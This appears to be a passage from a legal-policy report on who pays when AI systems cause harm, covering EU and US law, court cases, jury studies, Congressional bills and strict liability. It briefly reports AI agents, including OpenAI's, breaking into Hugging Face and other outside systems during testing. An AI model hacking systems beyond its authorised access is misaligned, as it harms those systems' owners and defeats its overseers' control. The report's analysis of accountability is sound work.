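In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have helped with some of these other claims. People would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law.

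On 22 October 2026, the European Parliament argued about reviving the withdrawn AI liability rules, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, and said everyone expects the manufacturer to pay in that case. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.

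Neither argument quite matches the gap in current law. The directive on defective products already treats an AI system that injures someone much as it treats the exploding charger. The AI Act sets duties and fines but gives an injured person no claim for compensation. A new law could add help for people who lose money or suffer discrimination, and for people harmed by agents that are still in testing.

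Testing has become a pressing issue because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. Under the product directive, a developer has a complete defence if it neither placed the agent on the market nor put it into service. Van Sparrentak wants a liability act that covers testing and development. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) also links the renewed debate to incidents before commercial release. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

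### Companies that put an agent to use

A company can't treat an agent it deploys as an employee who did wrong, because the law does not recognise software as a person who can commit a wrong. Air Canada tried something similar after its chatbot misled a customer, Jake Moffatt, in 2022. Moffatt was flying to a grandmother's funeral, and the chatbot said that travellers could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada refused the refund because its policy, on another page of its website, ruled out claims after travel.

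In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault, because a customer has no way of knowing that one part of a company's website is less reliable than another.

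Workday sells software that screens job applicants. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the company after applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software. One rejection allegedly arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Workday tried to pass responsibility to the employers, arguing that they made the hiring decisions.

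In July 2024 a federal judge in California let discrimination claims against Workday proceed on the theory that it was the employers' legal agent, meaning that it acted on their behalf. Employers had allegedly given Workday part of their traditional job of rejecting applicants. The judge distinguished its software from a spreadsheet that applies an employer's filter, because the software allegedly took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated, but a vendor whose recommendations largely settle the outcome now has reason to fear a lawsuit from people who are not its customers.

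Companies can also try to shift losses by contract. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the American bank JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses an AI agent causes. The EU product directive bans contract terms that limit liability to an injured person, but only for the kinds of damage it covers. A company therefore can't use its terms to avoid paying for a physical injury caused by a defective agent, but the directive doesn't stop it from using them to avoid paying for a bad trade. A consumer might still persuade a court that such a term is unfair.

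### Clinicians who follow or reject advice

A doctor commits malpractice by harming a patient through worse care than a competent colleague would have given. In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen applied this rule to AI advice. Doctors who give the standard dose are usually safe from liability, even if the software recommended a different dose that would have worked better. They risk liability if they give an unusual dose that harms the patient, even if the software recommended it. Doctors are therefore safest using the software to confirm what they would have done anyway, which wastes its advice when it could improve on standard care.

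Juries might not apply the rule this way. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. Software had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting advice to give standard care, but not for rejecting advice to give unusual care. They thus seemed to give some weight to the software's advice as well as to the standard of care.

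In a 2025 experiment, Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave 1,334 American adults a case in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |

In a study by Bernstein and colleagues, a radiologist who missed a problem was much harder to defend if an AI had found it, and was not reliably protected if the AI had missed it too. This puts pressure on radiologists to accept an AI's warnings, including false ones. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans and 90 of them are healthy. A radiologist who dismisses all 90 false alarms and misses one of the ten real problems has done well, but a jury hears only about the missed problem. Participants in the study were more lenient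 when they were told how often the AI was wrong.

Participants in both experiments read short descriptions, heard no expert witnesses, and did not have to agree on a verdict with other jurors, so the percentages predict real trials poorly. The direction of the effect matters more for oversight, because a clinician who expects to be sued for ignoring the agent will override it less often, and some of the overrides she no longer makes would have protected patients.

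Requiring clinicians to record a reason makes it harder for them to override a recommendation, but that record may be their best defence in court. A note such as "Fingers cold, halved the dose" shows a jury that the clinician acted on information the software didn't have. A hospital that wants honest overrides could also say clearly that it will defend staff who record a sensible reason. It would usually have to pay anyway, because an employer is liable for its clinicians' negligence.

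### Section 230 and recommended content

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, gives American platforms a protection that hospitals lack. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a defamatory video on YouTube, the victim can sue the user but generally not YouTube.

Courts disagree on whether Section 230 protects a platform when its software recommends a video. In 2019 a federal appeals court in New York held that it protected Facebook. In 2024 another, the Third Circuit, let a mother sue TikTok after its feed showed her ten-year-old daughter a video of a choking "challenge" and the girl died attempting it. The judges reasoned that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech. The Supreme Court declined to address the question in 2023 (Johnson, 2026, *European Courts Set a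 Dangerous Precedent for Platform Liability*). Section 230 fits AI assistants and AI-written summaries even less well, because the company's own model composes the text.

Many people who sue platforms now avoid the question by attacking the product's design. They argue that autoplay, endless feeds and engagement-based recommendations are harmful whatever the videos contain.

### Los Angeles and Buffalo

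The design argument succeeded in Los Angeles on 25 March 2026, when a jury found Meta and YouTube liable to a young woman who said their apps had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. The jury awarded her $6 million in total and assigned 70% of the compensatory damages to Meta and 30% to YouTube. This was a test case for many similar claims, and it shows that a jury can accept a platform's design as the cause of a user's injury. However, a jury's verdict does not set a precedent for other courts, and judges can reduce or overturn it.

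A different kind of design claim failed on 23 November 2026, when New York's highest court dismissed all the claims in a case over a racist mass shooting that killed ten people in Buffalo in 2022 (Goldman, 2026, *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*). Victims and their families said that social media platforms had addicted and radicalised the gunman. Four of the seven judges rejected the claims against Meta, YouTube and Reddit, holding that the attack was not a foreseeable result of their platforms' design and that the gunman's decision to commit murder broke the chain of causation. Claims against Discord, Twitch, 4chan and Amazon failed under Section 230, partly because the complaints had not identified any addictive features.

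In a footnote, the majority limited its ruling against the victims to cases in which the allegedly addictive features harmed the gunman rather than the people suing. Judge Caitlin Halligan, who supplied the majority's fourth vote, agreed with the three dissenters that the victims had properly alleged a wrongful, addictive design, and she had "little doubt" that a plaintiff could connect a platform's design to young users' mental health. Four of the seven judges therefore accepted much of the theory that won in Los Angeles, where the person suing was the user herself.

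Halligan worried that liability would spread very widely if it could rest on a correlation between using a platform and committing some harmful act. This is a problem for recommenders with billions of users, some of whom will commit crimes whatever they watch, but much less of one for the dosing agent. A person's decision also comes between the recommendation and the injury, but a clinician who accepts a dose does what the developer intended, so a court could hardly call her decision unforeseeable.

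### Meta's advertising algorithms in Germany

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform is exempt from liability for illegal material its users post if it doesn't know about the material and removes it promptly once it does. On 17 September 2026 a German court denied Meta this exemption over fraudulent Facebook and Instagram advertisements that used a business's logo and pictures of its founder to promote dubious investments. According to Johnson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, the judges relied on the control Meta exercises through its algorithms and advertising practices. They followed an EU court ruling that platforms can lose the exemption if their algorithms determine which content to show and in what order.

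Johnson objects that ranking is automatic, so it doesn't show that anyone at the company knows what an advertisement contains. Platforms would have to know about every illegal item or stop using the algorithms, and the fraudsters would go unpunished. The objection is strong for ordinary posts, which users upload in enormous numbers and almost every platform ranks. It is weaker for advertisements, because the platform takes money for each one and can check who is paying before it shows them. If courts extended the ruling to every ranked feed, the exemption would protect few large platforms, but if they confine it to advertising, the ruling will mainly make platforms check their customers.

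### Autonomy as an excuse in California

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". An airline that blamed its chatbot would need a different defence, as would a hospital that retrained its agent, because retraining is a modification.

Defendants keep every other defence under the section, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. In the dosing example, the company could not argue to a jury that the agent had acted autonomously. It could still argue that the patient would have lost the fingers to sepsis anyway, that no reasonable developer could have foreseen what the agent would learn, or that the clinician should have noticed the danger.

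A company that can't argue "the agent did it by itself" can still use much the same facts to raise a foreseeability defence, arguing that "nobody could have known the agent would do it". Unlike with the banned argument, the patient's lawyer can respond by asking what the company tested, why it allowed monthly retraining and whether similar agents had gone wrong before. The section therefore helps patients by moving the dispute to people's conduct, but they still have to prove negligence or some other claim to hold anyone liable.

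### Bills in Congress

Several American proposals would go further. One is the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced after AI companies disclosed that their agents had hacked outside systems. *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) describes it as a plan to impose civil and criminal penalties on developers whose agents commit hacking incidents. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack.

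This is a form of fault-based liability, and it covers only hacking. A patient with an overdose would gain nothing from it.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of a different bill, the CLAIM Act, on 7 October 2026. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The patient is a third party because the company's contract is with the hospital. Trahan's approach therefore looks more useful when a recommendation causes harm, though Hawley and Murphy's threatens a heavier penalty, because it could send executives to prison.

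An earlier bill by Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Senator Hawley's office). That would settle a question American courts have answered inconsistently and move US law closer to the EU directive. A Senate draft from September 2026 could have the opposite effect. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would create a duty of care for AI companies but override state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, it might displace rules like California's.

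### The case for and against strict liability

Most of these proposals leave open whether developers should pay even when they were careful. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. LaCasse reports a more specific version that would also cover deployers and would apply to serious physical injury or death connected to an AI-related cyber incident. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues that strict liability would shift risk from society to the companies that seek vast revenues from AI.

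An example shows where the two rules differ. Suppose a company's agent injures ten patients a year, at a cost of $500,000 per injury. A first round of extra tests would cost $1 million and prevent three injuries, saving $1.5 million. A second round would cost $2 million and prevent two more, saving $1 million. Counting only these costs, just the first round is worthwhile.

If courts know all this, the company runs the first round of tests and skips the second under either rule. Under negligence, it runs the first round because a court would otherwise call it careless. It then owes nothing for the remaining seven injuries, and the patients bear the $3.5 million in losses. Under strict liability, it runs the first round because that is cheaper than compensating three more patients, and it pays the $3.5 million itself.

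Negligence and strict liability lead to different levels of care when a court can't tell which tests a careful company would have run, which is likely with learning agents. Under negligence, the company might skip even the first round of tests and owe nothing. Under strict liability, skipping that round would cost it $5 million in compensation, even if the court doesn't understand reinforcement learning. The company knows far more about its agent than any court does, and strict liability gives it a reason to use that knowledge.

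Strict liability can also drive useful products off the market. If the company earns $3 million a year from the agent before these costs, it makes $2 million under negligence but loses $1.5 million under strict liability. It might withdraw the agent even if the agent saves 100 lives a year, because the people saved don't pay the company for that benefit. Raising the price would help only if hospitals could afford it.

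Opponents in Congress mostly make a broader argument about competition. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Republican senators at the hearing said the United States must not fall behind China. That is a reason to keep companies' costs low, but if the company doesn't pay for an injury, the patient, an insurer or the taxpayer will.

Product liability is a partial compromise, because the company pays even if it was not at fault, but only if the product was defective. An agent that recommends the best dose known to medicine is not defective just because a patient reacts badly. Nobody yet knows when courts will find a system defective if it helps most patients but harms a few. The EU directive also lets governments set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for people who can't recover damages from anyone. A levy on medical AI could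 fund such a scheme and spread the cost of injuries across the industry, though it would do less to reward the most careful companies.

### The June dose under these rules

Suppose the hospital put the agent into service in March 2027 and the patient lost two fingers that June. The table shows who would probably pay under the new directive in an EU country and under current law in California.

| Version of the injury | In the EU | In California |
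|---|---|---|
| Everyone took care, and the company had agreed to monthly retraining | The company, if the court finds the June policy defective | Perhaps nobody, unless the court treats the agent as a defective product |
| The hospital retrained the agent against the company's instructions, and the company had no means of updating it | The hospital, as manufacturer, if the modification was substantial | The hospital, if retraining was careless |
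| The clinician accepted a dangerous dose without examining the patient | The company in full, if the agent was defective; the hospital may also be liable under national law | The hospital, for the clinician's negligence, and perhaps the company |
| The agent proposed a safe dose and the clinician carelessly replaced it with a dangerous one | The hospital, under national law | The hospital |

As the third row shows, the company can't reduce what it owes the patient in the EU by arguing that the clinician should have caught the error, but it can in California. Defendants in negligence cases there each owe only their own share of the damages for pain and suffering, so a jury that blames the clinician for 60% of the injury reduces what the company owes. If real juries blame people more than machines, as participants in the car-crash experiments did, adding a reviewer could save a Californian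 developer money.

In the first row, the patient needs the June policy to show what the agent had learned, and the hospital may hold the only copy. The EU directive requires defendants to disclose only evidence they have, and it doesn't regulate disclosure by anyone who isn't being sued. A patient who sues only the company may therefore have to use national procedure to get the policy from the hospital. If the July retraining has overwritten the June version, nobody can run it again, and the patient will have to rely on the log and the presumptions.
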